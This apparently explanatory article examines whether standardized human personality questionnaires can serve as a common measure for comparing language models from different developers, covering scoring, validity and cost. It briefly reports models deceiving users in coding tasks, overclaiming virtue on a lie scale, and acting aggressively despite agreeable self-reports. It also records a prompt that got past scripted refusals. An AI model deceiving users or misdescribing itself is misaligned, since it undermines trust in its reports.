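# Standardized personality questionnaires as a common measure for comparing AI developers' models

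## How a personality questionnaire is given to a language model

A personality questionnaire, or trait inventory, is a fixed list of statements about how a person thinks, feels and behaves. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, and a scoring rule turns the ratings into a number for each of several traits, such as agreeableness or extraversion. Psychologists wrote these inventories for people, but since at least 2022 researchers have also given them to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and scored the answers by the same rules. Any tester can send the same statements to any developer's model, so the inventories are an obvious candidate for a common measure of model character. Whether regulators, auditors and researchers should adopt them for that purpose is disputed.

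The reports that AI developers publish are a poor guide to how their models differ in character, for example in which is warmer, which flatters and which lectures its users. This is a problem for people outside the industry who want to compare models, such as an auditor or a school authority choosing a tutoring tool.

### What developers report now

With a major release, developers usually publish a system card, which sets out the model's test results and the risks they see in it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, has a section on character traits, with scores from an automated audit. An investigator model conducts about 4,100 sessions with the model under test, working from some 2,100 mostly handwritten scenario descriptions. It plays the users, writes the instructions and supplies the tools. A separate judge model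 then reads the transcripts and grades the tested model on several dozen dimensions. Ten concern character, including warmth, intellectual depth, condescension toward the user and "character drift", the loss of desirable traits over a very long interaction. This kind of test is a behavioural evaluation, which scores what a model does in a task or conversation and does not rely on how it describes itself.

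On this measure, Mythos 5.1 scored as less warm, less funny, and more dismissive or moralizing than its predecessor, Mythos 5. Anthropic warns that the absolute values partly reflect the mix of scenarios, and considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models. However, its discussion of character compares Mythos 5.1 only with other Claude models, and the judge was also a Claude model.

The closest thing to a questionnaire in the card is the set of automated interviews in the model welfare chapter, in which the model answers questions about its circumstances and rates its own sentiment. The concern Mythos 5.1 expressed most often in these interviews was that its self-reports might not be valid, since training may have taught it to answer positively. Anthropic has kept the audit in later releases. Its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the audit as the most comprehensive alignment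 test the company runs, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, lists both the audit and the automated interviews in the card that followed in November.

The alignment and monitorability chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) have no headings on personality or character. The alignment chapter covers whether the model obeys restrictions, whether it deceives users during coding work or when its search tool is broken, and how it behaves in realistic work environments. Monitorability is, roughly, how well overseers can detect what a model is doing from its reasoning and actions. The alignment part of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two sister models, also opens with restrictions and deception.

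Anthropic's system card includes a warmth score for Claude, but OpenAI's has no comparable score for GPT-6. Neither company lists a personality inventory among the tests in its card. An inventory would at least score both models on the same traits.

### What the inventories contain

Most of the inventories that researchers give to models measure five broad personality traits known as the Big Five. Psychologists derived these traits from language, reasoning that speakers will eventually have a word for any difference between people that matters in daily life. This idea is called the lexical hypothesis. They collected adjectives such as "talkative", "lazy" and "anxious", asked people to rate themselves or others on them, and applied factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together. Five groups appeared repeatedly, and the American psychologist Lewis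 Goldberg named them the Big Five.

The five traits are openness to experience (curiosity, creativity), conscientiousness (diligence, self-control), extraversion (energy, sociability), agreeableness (kindness, cooperation) and neuroticism (anxiety, emotional instability). Each divides into narrower facets, such as gregariousness within extraversion. The traits summarize how ratings of people vary, and language models' answers may not vary in the same way.

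The inventories differ considerably in length. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023), the most thorough early attempt to apply psychologists' standards of measurement to models, used two. The main one, the IPIP-NEO, has 300 items (single statements or questions) and scores 30 facets as well as the five traits. It is an open-source counterpart to the Revised NEO Personality Inventory and draws on the International Personality Item Pool, a public collection Goldberg created. The other, the Big Five Inventory (BFI), has 44 short items such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative". Many later studies use a 120-item version of the IPIP-NEO by the psychologist John Johnson.

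The BFI-2, a revision of the BFI, appeared in 2017. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) describes it as having 60 items and 15 facets, and as renaming neuroticism "negative emotionality" and openness "open-mindedness". The Short Dark Triad measures narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness). A high score on any of these three traits would look alarming in a safety report.

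### One administration, step by step

A person taking a personality questionnaire reads the instructions and fills in the form, but there is no equivalent standard procedure for a language model, so the tester has to create one. The tester's choices make up the administration protocol, which includes the wording of the prompt, the answer format, the order of the items, the sampling settings, the scoring rule and anything else that stays fixed during the test.

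Giving a personality questionnaire to a language model begins with the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any user's message. In a consumer chatbot, the developer supplies a long system prompt. A tester who reaches the same model through a programming interface can write a different one or leave it empty, so the model they test may behave rather differently from the product people use.

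Serapio-García and colleagues built each prompt from a preamble, the item and a closing part that listed the possible answers. The preamble told the model to respond in keeping with a short biography, such as that of someone who works in an animal shelter and likes mushroom ravioli, and then introduced the statement to rate. They used 50 biographies, five wordings of the instruction and five ways of presenting the answers, which made 1,250 versions of each item. Across the 419 items in all their tests, each model gave 523,750 answers. The biographies served a statistical purpose, which is explained in the discussion of reliability below.

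The tester must also decide whether to send items singly or together. Serapio-García and colleagues sent them singly so that no answer could depend on an earlier item. Sending the whole form at once is cheaper but does not always work. In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025), a DeepSeek model returned only about 50 answers to a request containing all 120 items of the shorter IPIP-NEO, and ChatGPT returned at most 101, so the researchers sent the items in six batches of 20 instead.

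The answer options may be digits, letters or phrases, in rising or falling order. One of the prompts in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), for a ten-item version of the BFI, required exactly one of five phrases from "Disagree strongly" to "Agree strongly" and warned that any other words would make the response invalid. Such warnings are useful because some models have answered personality items with a scripted reminder that they are AI systems and cannot make such assessments. *LLMs Simulate Big Five Personality Traits* (2024) got past most of these refusals by adding the sentence "Answer as if you were a person", though Llama 2 still declined two items. A model that follows this instruction may be describing an imagined human rather than its own tendencies.

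There are two common ways to read the model's answer. The simpler is to let the model write and search the text for a valid response. *PsyAgent* (2026) prompts the model for a single digit from 1 to 5, and a program records the first such digit in the output, or 3, the neutral midpoint, if there is none. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so a second run can give a different digit, and a careful tester repeats the item and averages the results.

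The other method is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the permitted answers, without having it write a response. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). For example, after the item "I make time for people who need help", a model might give the digits 1 to 5 the probabilities 0.02, 0.05, 0.18, 0.55 and 0.20. The most probable answer is 4, so the tester records 4. A tester could also record the probability-weighted average, 3.86, which takes all five probabilities into account. *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models* (2022) used the most probable answer to score two early models, BERT and GPT-2, after rewriting 50 items as sentences to complete. The paper also noted that a model may favour an answer phrase because it is more common in the training text, regardless of the item.

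Serapio-García and colleagues likewise ranked the answer options by probability. This method is difficult to apply across developers because some commercial interfaces do not expose token probabilities. A tester who wants one protocol for every model may have to use generated text instead.

Scoring is arithmetic. Some items are reverse-keyed, which means that agreement with them lowers the trait score. On a scale from 1 to 5 the scorer replaces an answer x to such an item with 6 − x, and then averages all the items that belong to the trait. Here are four invented items for agreeableness, with the answers a model might give:

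| Item | Answer | Keying | Scored as |
|---|---|---|---|
| I make time for people who need help. | 4 | normal | 4 |
| I give others the benefit of the doubt. | 5 | normal | 5 |
| I enjoy pointing out other people's mistakes. | 2 | reversed | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| I stay polite when someone is rude to me. | 5 | normal | 5 |

The total is 18, so the agreeableness score is 18 ÷ 4 = 4.5. A scorer who forgot to reverse the third item would report 4.0.

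Reverse-keyed items guard against acquiescence, the tendency to agree with items whatever their content. A model that answered 4 to all four statements would score 3.5 here, even though its answers carry no information about agreeableness. If two of the four items were reverse-keyed instead of one, the same answers would average 3, the midpoint of the scale.

The rule for missing answers matters just as much. Suppose the model refuses the second item. If the scorer records a 3 for an unreadable answer, the score falls from 4.5 to 4.0. If the scorer drops the item and averages the remaining three, the score is 4.33. The gap between 4.0 and 4.33 comes entirely from the scorer's rule. Scores for two developers' models that refuse at different rates could differ by that much even if the models don't differ in character. Prompt wording and response format can also change the scores, as *FATE-5*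 (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

### Conditions for trusting a score

Psychologists use a set of standards to decide what conclusions a score such as the 4.5 can support. Four of these standards matter for comparing models.

Reliability is the degree to which a score stays the same when the tester repeats the measurement or changes its incidental details. If a model scores 4.5 on agreeableness on Monday and 3.1 on Tuesday under the same protocol, the test is unreliable for that model. Psychologists also look for consistency inside the test, most often with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of k items,

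α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total score).

If four items each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated, the variance of their total is 4 and alpha is 0. If they instead rise and fall together enough to give the total a variance of 10, alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.8. Alpha can be negative when answers to items on the same trait are negatively correlated.

The formula needs respondents who differ from one another, and a single model is more like a single respondent. Serapio-García and colleagues therefore used the 50 biographies to make one model produce many different sets of answers. They found alphas between −0.55 and 0.67 for PaLM 62B, a Google model not trained to follow instructions, while reliability for instruction-trained versions of the same size averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. These high figures measure how consistently a model answers while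 playing a range of assigned characters, which a model could do well without having a settled character of its own.

Construct validity is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the trait it is named after. A scale labelled "agreeableness" would lack it if the scores mostly tracked how readily a model says yes. Researchers can check whether two inventories for the same trait agree (convergent validity) and whether they agree more with each other than with scales for different traits (discriminant validity). In the 2023 study, the average correlation between matching scales of the IPIP-NEO and the BFI was 0.90 for the largest instruction-trained PaLM model and for GPT-4o, compared with 0.05 for PaLM 62B. For discriminant validity, the researchers required this correlation to exceed the correlations with non-matching scales by at least 0.40 on average. GPT-4o passed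 with a gap of 0.48, and GPT-3.5 Turbo failed with a gap of 0.28.

Criterion validity is how well a score predicts something measured separately, such as behaviour. An agreeableness score would have criterion validity if, for example, models with higher scores also wrote fewer hostile replies to rude users. Serapio-García and colleagues tested criterion validity with 11 further questionnaires. For example, they checked whether high agreeableness scores went with low scores on an aggression scale, as they do in people. For the larger instruction-trained models, they mostly did. This is weaker evidence than a record of behaviour, because the same model filled in both questionnaires under the same assigned biography. A model that had learned from its training text that kind people seldom call themselves aggressive would produce the same correlation however it behaved.

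Measurement invariance is the condition that a test relates to its trait in the same way in every group, so that equal scores mean equal levels of the trait. It fails if two models treat users with equal kindness, but one answers 5 to "I feel other people's sadness" and the other answers 3 because its developer trained it not to claim feelings. Psychologists often write the expected answer to item i as

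expected answer = aᵢ + bᵢ × trait level,

where aᵢ is the item's starting point and bᵢ is how strongly the answer responds to the trait. Invariance requires the same aᵢ and the same bᵢ in every group. In the example the second developer's training has lowered aᵢ by two points for that item, and a comparison of averages would mistake the shift for a difference in kindness. High reliability offers no protection here, since the second model might answer 3 every single time.

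### What people do with the scores

How much of this a score needs depends on how it is used. In exploratory research, a scientist might give a model an inventory to see, for example, whether its answers change with the system prompt or with a new training method. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave models seven instruments, covering moral foundations, utilitarian judgement and sadistic impulse as well as the Big Five. It scored each instrument separately, did not combine the results into a single personality score, and used the instruments to draw out responses rather than to diagnose. This kind of research can be useful even if a scale is doubtful. When a researcher compares a model with itself under two prompts, the developer's training is the same in both conditions, so an error in an item's baseline may largely cancel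 out.

Comparisons across developers lack that safeguard. An auditor who compares a score of 4.5 from one company's model with a 3.9 from another's needs measurement invariance, and needs both companies to have followed the same administration protocol, including the rule for handling refusals.

Reporting scores to outsiders also requires criterion validity, meaning that the scores predict how the model behaves. A developer might print the scores in its system card, or a regulator might require them, as rules such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act already do for other safety information. The readers would then include officials, journalists and customers who have never seen the questionnaire items. They would take "agreeableness 4.5" in its everyday sense, as a statement about how the model will treat people.

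The dispute is about whether to report the scores and use them to compare models. Exploratory research continues however the dispute is settled, and a researcher who thinks the scores don't belong in a system card can still find them worth studying.

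## The case for a common questionnaire

People who want to report and compare the scores argue that every developer's model can take the same test, that the test costs very little, and that anyone can repeat it through the programming interface (API) that developers sell to ordinary customers. They can add that psychologists have studied these inventories for decades. One can accept these arguments without believing that models have personalities in the human sense.

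### The same items for every model

Even if OpenAI published a warmth score as Anthropic does, the two companies might define warmth differently. A standardized inventory avoids this problem because no AI developer wrote its items or scoring rule. Jiang, Xu and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, called standardized, quantified evaluation of machine behaviour "a crux" of understanding language models. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025), which gave models both inventories and therapy-style questions, adds that inventory scores place a model's output within a familiar human scoring system and allow direct comparison.

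A school authority choosing among five tutoring systems could give them all the same 300-item questionnaire, without waiting for their developers to agree on what warmth means. It could also compare each result with the average for human respondents, which it couldn't do with a score that a developer invented for its own models.

Researchers have made such comparisons since 2023. In *Who is ChatGPT?*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) assembled PsychoBench, an early attempt at a shared battery, from thirteen published questionnaires on personality, relationships, motivation and emotional ability, with 512 items in all. They gave each questionnaire ten times to five now-obsolete models from OpenAI and Meta, shuffling the items each time, and took human averages from earlier studies. On the BFI, GPT-4 averaged 4.8 for agreeableness, GPT-3.5 Turbo 4.4 and the smallest Llama 2 model 3.8, against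 3.6 for the human sample. Scores therefore differed between two models from the same company as well as between models from different companies.

More recent studies cover more developers. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, gave the BFI-2 to six models, found significant differences on four of the five traits, and presented the results as relevant to choosing and governing AI systems. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave 11 inventories to 22 models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and the Russian companies Yandex and Sber. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 56 models, the largest panel on a single inventory,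 and compared them with 20,993 people.

So far each team has chosen its own inventories and method of administering them, and the results can conflict. Fedorinina and colleagues reported high neuroticism in almost all their models. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, most models scored comparatively high on emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism. The first team worked in Russian and sent each questionnaire all at once, while the second worked in Chinese and English and sent one item at a time. They also used different inventories and mostly different models, so it is impossible to tell which of these differences caused the disagreement.

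In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) observe that people already use personality inventories to compare AI systems and to back claims about governance. They criticize the practice, but supporters can treat their observation as an argument for agreeing on one inventory and one protocol. If the comparisons will happen anyway, it is better that they follow the same rules.

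A common test does not guarantee a full set of answers. The nine models in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures* left 13% of items without a valid answer, even with up to five attempts at each. The rate ranged from 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2, so a comparison between those two would rest on rather different sets of answered items.

### The evidence that the test measures something

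Giving every model the same questionnaire is useful only if the answers form a coherent measurement. The main evidence that they can comes from *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, a peer-reviewed paper by Serapio-García and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

The team tested 18 models from Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. Six were base models, which are trained only to continue text, and the other twelve had also been trained to follow instructions. Each model answered every questionnaire under all 1,250 prompt variations.

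The team called a model's scores valid only if three measures of reliability, including Cronbach's alpha, each reached 0.70. Matching scales of the two inventories also had to correlate at 0.60 or more, and those correlations had to exceed the ones between non-matching scales by 0.40.

The best models passed the reliability check easily. Alpha for GPT-4o lay between 0.95 and 0.97 on the five traits of the IPIP-NEO, and for Flan-PaLM 540B, the largest Google model in the study, between 0.95 and 0.98. The small Flan-PaLM 8B managed 0.75 to 0.93. The validity results varied more, as this selection shows:

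| Model | Correlation between matching scales (0.60 needed) | Average gap over non-matching scales (0.40 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (base) | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |

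Training to follow instructions made the largest difference. In all six pairs of same-sized models, the two inventories agreed much better for the trained version than for the base version. Among trained models, larger ones generally did better, but only five of the 18 reached the required gap of 0.40. For the others, the score on one trait partly duplicated the scores on the rest, which weakens the claim that the inventory measured five separate traits.

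The additional questionnaires gave results similar to those psychologists find in people. In Flan-PaLM 540B, for example, higher conscientiousness scores correlated with higher scores for valuing achievement (0.74) and conformity (0.73). In the instruction-tuned PaLM models, extraversion scores rose with scores for positive emotion and fell with scores for negative emotion.

Two questionnaires can agree for uninteresting reasons, so the team also checked whether questionnaire scores matched the models' writing. Four models, one from each developer, wrote social media posts under 2,250 prompts, and separate software rated the personality that the posts conveyed. Questionnaire scores correlated with these ratings at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. This comparison favors the models because each prompt told the model which trait to display and how strongly,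 while the people had not been told to act out extremes. The same instruction therefore shaped both the model's questionnaire answers and its posts.

All these coefficients, like the reliability figures, describe a single model playing different characters, which is an important limit on their use as evidence for a common metric. The framework includes no test of whether a score gap between GPT-4o and Llama 2 means the same as a gap between two people.

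The results also come from superseded models, the newest of which is an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Supporters can reasonably hope that current models would do at least as well, since the scores became more coherent with size and training, but that is an extrapolation. The team noted that the gains from size may already have been levelling off.

The researchers nonetheless call the method a "construct validated auditing tool" in their paper, and say developers could use it before release to predict toxic behaviour across many tasks. St John's College, Cambridge, reports in *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* that they believe their public code and data could help others audit advanced models before release, and that regulation is urgently needed to ensure transparency and prevent misuse. One of their concerns is that prompts can shift a chatbot's apparent personality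 and make it more persuasive.

### What it would cost

Suppose an auditor gives the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 20 models, using 50 variations of the prompt. This takes 300 × 50 = 15,000 calls per model, or 300,000 in total. At about 100 tokens a call, the audit uses about 30 million tokens.

Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, and at that rate the comparison would cost about $120. It would cost about $60 at the Sonnet 5.5 rate of $2 and about $240 at the Fable 5.2 rate of $8. Other developers charge different prices. Output tokens usually cost more than input tokens, but a one-digit answer uses very few of them.

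The main uncertainty in the cost is reasoning, because some current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and the tester pays for it. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) tested four Claude models on questionnaire items in October. Three of them needed at most five output tokens per answer, but users cannot turn off reasoning on Opus 5.5, so it had to be allowed up to 1,024. Assuming output costs five times as much as input, the bill would rise to about $6,300 if all 300,000 answers used that full allowance.

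The full protocol of Serapio-García and colleagues collects 523,750 answers per model. An auditor running it on 20 models would need about 10.5 million calls, which would cost roughly $4,200 with the models' reasoning turned off.

Tests in which a model carries out long tasks as an agent cost much more. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 task attempts by nine models. It also reports that a single run of the GAIA benchmark can cost up to $2,829 for a frontier model.

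| Exercise | Models | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| IPIP-NEO, 50 prompts, short answers | 20 | $120 |
| Full Serapio-García protocol, short answers | 20 | $4,200 |
| IPIP-NEO, 50 prompts, maximum reasoning | 20 | $6,300 |
| One GAIA run | 1 | up to $2,829 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, nine benchmarks | 9 | $40,000 |

The leaderboard's attempts cost about $1.84 each, while a questionnaire call with a short answer costs 0.04 cents. If each of the 4,100 sessions in Anthropic's character audit also cost about $1.84, which is only a guess, auditing a single model would cost about $7,500. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, suggests that thorough work on new capabilities costs even more, perhaps millions of dollars a year.

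Most of these expensive tests measure what a model can do, so a questionnaire could not replace them. The dollar figures also leave out staff time, which for a small questionnaire study would probably cost more than the tokens. Even so, a university department, a newspaper or a small country's regulator could afford a $120 test and repeat it at every release.

Low cost also makes repeated testing affordable, which helps with a known weakness of questionnaires. *When AI Takes the Couch* warns that a single audit under neutral conditions can give false reassurance, because a change of role, tone or earlier conversation can produce a very different profile. It recommends testing under several such conditions, in repeated sessions and on successive versions of a product. Testing under ten conditions would raise the cost from $120 to about $1,200.

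### Repeating the test from outside

To repeat Anthropic's character audit exactly, an outsider would need the scenario descriptions, the investigator model's set-up and the same judge model. Repeating a questionnaire requires the items, the protocol and an account with each developer. Scoring is arithmetic, so it requires no judge, and two auditors who start from the same answers will calculate the same score.

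*Measuring Behavioural Signatures* shows how much researchers can learn about models with ordinary access. In April 2026, its researchers put 157 items to nine models in two languages, five times each, for a total of 14,130 planned queries. They used official or authorized APIs, sent every item as a separate request, and published the answers and code. An algorithm trained on the other runs identified a model from its answers in one run 81 to 83% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. The answers therefore carry a repeatable signature of each model, but this does not show that they measure a trait such as agreeableness.

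Some questionnaires give more stable scores than others. Fedorinina and colleagues repeated each test three times at each of four randomness settings for the models' output. Scores on the BFI-2 and on an older questionnaire with 16 personality factors hardly changed, while scores for depression and anxiety varied much more. This is a reason to base a common test on a general personality questionnaire and leave out clinical scales.

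Other teams can also reuse a published battery quickly. *Shachi* (2025), which presents a framework for simulating groups of AI agents, reran PsychoBench on one of the Llama 2 models that PsychoBench originally tested. With the original set-up, completing all the scales took only a few minutes.

They could do this because Meta had released the model's weights, so anyone could still run it. With a closed model, an outsider gets whatever version the developer is serving that day. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures* tried a second wording of the instructions in June and found that some scores changed, but it could not rule out that the models had changed in the meantime. A common protocol would have to record exact model versions and dates, and once a developer withdrew a version, no one could check its score.

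### What psychologists already know

Established personality inventories come with a large body of earlier work that a new test for AI systems would lack. The IPIP-NEO is in the public domain, as *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) notes, and researchers have translated it into many languages and validated the translations. Fedorinina and colleagues took all 11 of their Russian questionnaires from published sources. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) offers its scales in eight languages, including Arabic and Japanese, so a regulator in Riyadh or Tokyo would not need to begin with an English test.

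Testers can also check a model's scores against predictions from earlier research, such as the link between openness and creativity. A developer's new index of "character drift" has no comparable literature behind it.

Some standardized questionnaires also include ways to detect bad answers. The revised Eysenck Personality Questionnaire, one of those used in PsychoBench, has a 21-item "lying" scale with questions such as "Are all your habits good and desirable ones?" Few people can honestly say yes to many of these. Human averages were about 7, while GPT-4 scored 18. A psychologist who saw that score from a person would be suspicious of the rest of their answers. The result is a reason not to take GPT-4's self-description at face value, but the questionnaire did include a way to find the problem.

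Some of the existing human data for these questionnaires is weaker than it looks. The human averages in PsychoBench came from whatever studies were available. Those for the BFI came from 1,221 young people in three Chinese provinces, and those for a questionnaire on sex roles came from 151 people in Montreal. A report that a model is "more agreeable than the average human" may therefore compare it with teenagers and students in southern China. The sample of 20,993 people that Meyer and colleagues used for the IPIP-NEO is a much better basis for comparison. Existing translations don't solve every problem either, since *AIPsychoBench* notes that models often refuse to answer unmodified human scales.

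### A public measure with known faults

Supporters can concede much of this and still defend the questionnaire, because the alternative today is private measures that outsiders cannot compare. Those measures also have errors, and readers have few ways to estimate them. If the size of the questionnaire's errors were known, readers could at least judge how much to discount the result.

Outsiders can find and correct faults in a public questionnaire. Meyer and colleagues intended their study as a criticism of such questionnaires. They found that most of the variation between models came from a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale, regardless of the item's content. They could establish this because the 300 items and the scoring rule are public and dozens of models could take the same test. Knowing this, a tester can balance the normal and reverse-keyed items and report the size of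 the tendency next to the trait score. Outsiders have no similar way to examine a score based on private scenarios.

This is the supporters' best reply, but it holds only if the score at least partly reflects how a model treats people. If the difference between a 4.5 and a 3.9 comes mostly from answering habits, a school authority that relies on it could make a worse choice than one with no score. Gregory Serapio-García accepts this condition. He told St John's College, Cambridge, that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and then behave aggressively in real tasks, and that there is no point in setting rules without knowing what they measure.

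## The case for keeping human questionnaires out of AI governance

Opponents of the questionnaires agree with Gregory Serapio-García that nobody should set rules without knowing what is being measured, and they think nobody yet knows what a personality score measures in a language model. Psychologists validated the questionnaires on people, and models produce their answers differently, so opponents argue that the decades of supporting evidence do not apply to models. They accept further experiments by researchers but say regulators and auditors should not rely on the results.

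The view is older than ChatGPT. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) favored designing new tests for AI, using methods from psychology, over reusing human intelligence tests.

### The argument in steps

The fullest statement comes from Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. They compare giving a human test to a language model with putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, and a reading of zero would not mean that it had died. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

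1. A psychological test is an instrument calibrated on a particular population. Its items, scoring and interpretation depend on how people in that population answered.
2. Language models do not belong to that population.
3. In a new population, a score measures the same trait only if the items relate to the trait in the same way as before (measurement invariance).
4. Nobody has shown this for language models, and they have failed the checks that researchers have run.
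5. Therefore nobody should read a model's score as a measure of the human trait, and researchers should develop tests for AI systems instead.

Premise 1 describes how psychologists build an inventory. They write items for a target group such as English-speaking adults, collect answers from a sample, replace the weak items and try again. This is uncontroversial, but a test built this way can still be useful outside its first population. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier paper from the same group, points out that psychologists often use tests with new populations and check whether the tests still work.

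Models fall outside the population of English-speaking adults (premise 2), though this matters only if they also answer differently. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, found evidence that they do. When slight changes of wording greatly altered the meaning, people's and models' answers diverged, even for CENTAUR, a model fine-tuned on data from psychology. This weakens a supporter's possible reply that models may have picked up human habits of answering by learning from text written by millions of such adults.

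Models also differ from people in how they answer personality items. People who agree with "I worry about things" tend to disagree with "I keep my cool". In Meyer and colleagues' human sample, the correlation between normally keyed and reverse-keyed items ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 across the five traits. Across their 56 models, it was positive, from 0.61 to 0.81, so models that agreed more with one kind of statement also tended to agree more with its opposite.

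Supporters have more room to disagree about invariance (premise 3). An auditor comparing two chatbots needs the test to work the same way for both, but not necessarily for people. Sühr and colleagues answer that auditors can't assume invariance between models either. Their example is MMLU, a knowledge benchmark with 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions. A developer could raise a model's overall score by training it more on law, but it would be absurd to conclude that the model's general intelligence had grown. Training a model to sound modest might shift its personality scores in the same way. Supporters who compare models only with each other also give up the comparison with human averages, which was one attraction of using a human inventory.

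Strict invariance is a demanding standard, and some human surveys fail it. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, notes that its underlying survey does not meet the standard across human populations. This failure is a reason for caution when using the survey to compare countries, and it hardly strengthens the case for using it to compare chatbots.

The evidence that models fail the checks (premise 4) is weaker than the rest of the argument. Sühr and colleagues ran the BFI-2 100 times on a 2023 version of GPT-4 and examined the item "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which should reflect open-mindedness. The item's loading (the strength of its link with the trait) was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 in GPT-4's answers. The squared loading is the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains, which was 36% for people and about 6% for GPT-4.

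However, 100 runs of one model differ mainly because of random sampling, whereas 470 people differ as individuals. A model with a completely stable character would answer almost identically every time, leaving little variation for any trait to explain. GPT-4 never varied its answer on 18 of the 60 items, so the team had to drop them. The researchers accept that treating a model as a population is disputable. They add that their earlier experiments, which created variation in other ways, such as assigning personas, did not find invariance either.

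Other studies support this conclusion but do not settle the matter. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) examined tests of sexism, racism and morality, and found them unreliable when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options. However, *GYROval* reports that another team found the human pattern of values in models' answers under particular prompts. Models may therefore be able to show human-like structure, but if that structure depends on the prompt, it is a poor basis for describing a model's lasting character.

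Similar averages are even weaker evidence. In one human sample, average BFI-2 scores ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on the five-point scale. A model that gave the same answer to every item would also score near 3, so a study that finds "human-like" averages has barely tested whether the model has a personality.

The conclusion that models need new tests goes further than the premises. The premises show that we cannot yet justify reading a model's agreeableness score as human agreeableness, but they leave open whether a human questionnaire could be made to work. Sühr and colleagues say they cannot prove that models lack personality. Their recommendation of new tests also depends on the claim that human traits are a poor place to start, and they suggest that some, such as anxiety, may be meaningless for a model. For governance, it is enough for now that the human reading of the score is unjustified,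 since a regulator should have evidence for that reading before relying on it.

### Definition before measurement

Similar problems arise well beyond personality testing. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) distinguish a construct, such as teacher effectiveness, which can't be observed directly, from its operationalization, the procedure used to measure it. They trace many harms caused by computer systems to mismatches between the two.

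One of their examples is US healthcare software that selects patients for extra care. The software was meant to find the patients with the greatest needs, but it used predicted costs as a stand-in for need. Black patients had often cost less than white patients with the same needs because they had less access to care. Only 18% of the patients one such system selected were Black.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, apply this thinking to generative AI and divide measurement into four levels. For a school authority that wants an agreeable tutoring system, the first level is the background concept, which covers everything people might mean by "agreeable". The second is the systematized concept, an explicit definition such as "corrects mistakes without belittling the pupil and never praises a wrong answer".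 The third is the measurement instrument, perhaps a set of pupils' mistakes with guidelines for rating the tutor's replies. The fourth is the measurements themselves.

A school authority that adopts the BFI also adopts a definition that psychologists wrote for people. The invented item "I make time for people who need help", from the earlier scoring example, makes sense for a busy person who could be doing something else, but a chatbot answers whoever writes to it. Without its own definition, the authority might also fail to notice that a tutor that flatters pupils scores as highly as a kind one. If the authority writes its own definition, teachers and parents can object to it even if they know nothing about statistics.

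After defining a concept, researchers validate the instrument that measures it. Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of validity, from whether the scores look plausible to what happens when people act on them, and they treat validity as a matter of degree. Wallach and colleagues add that researchers must re-examine an instrument whenever they use it in a new context, and that high-stakes uses need stronger evidence.

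They reject applying human tests to AI models without validation, but would let researchers repurpose an existing test after showing that it is valid enough for the new purpose. This position is easier to defend than a ban on all human tests.

### The same weakness in AI benchmarks

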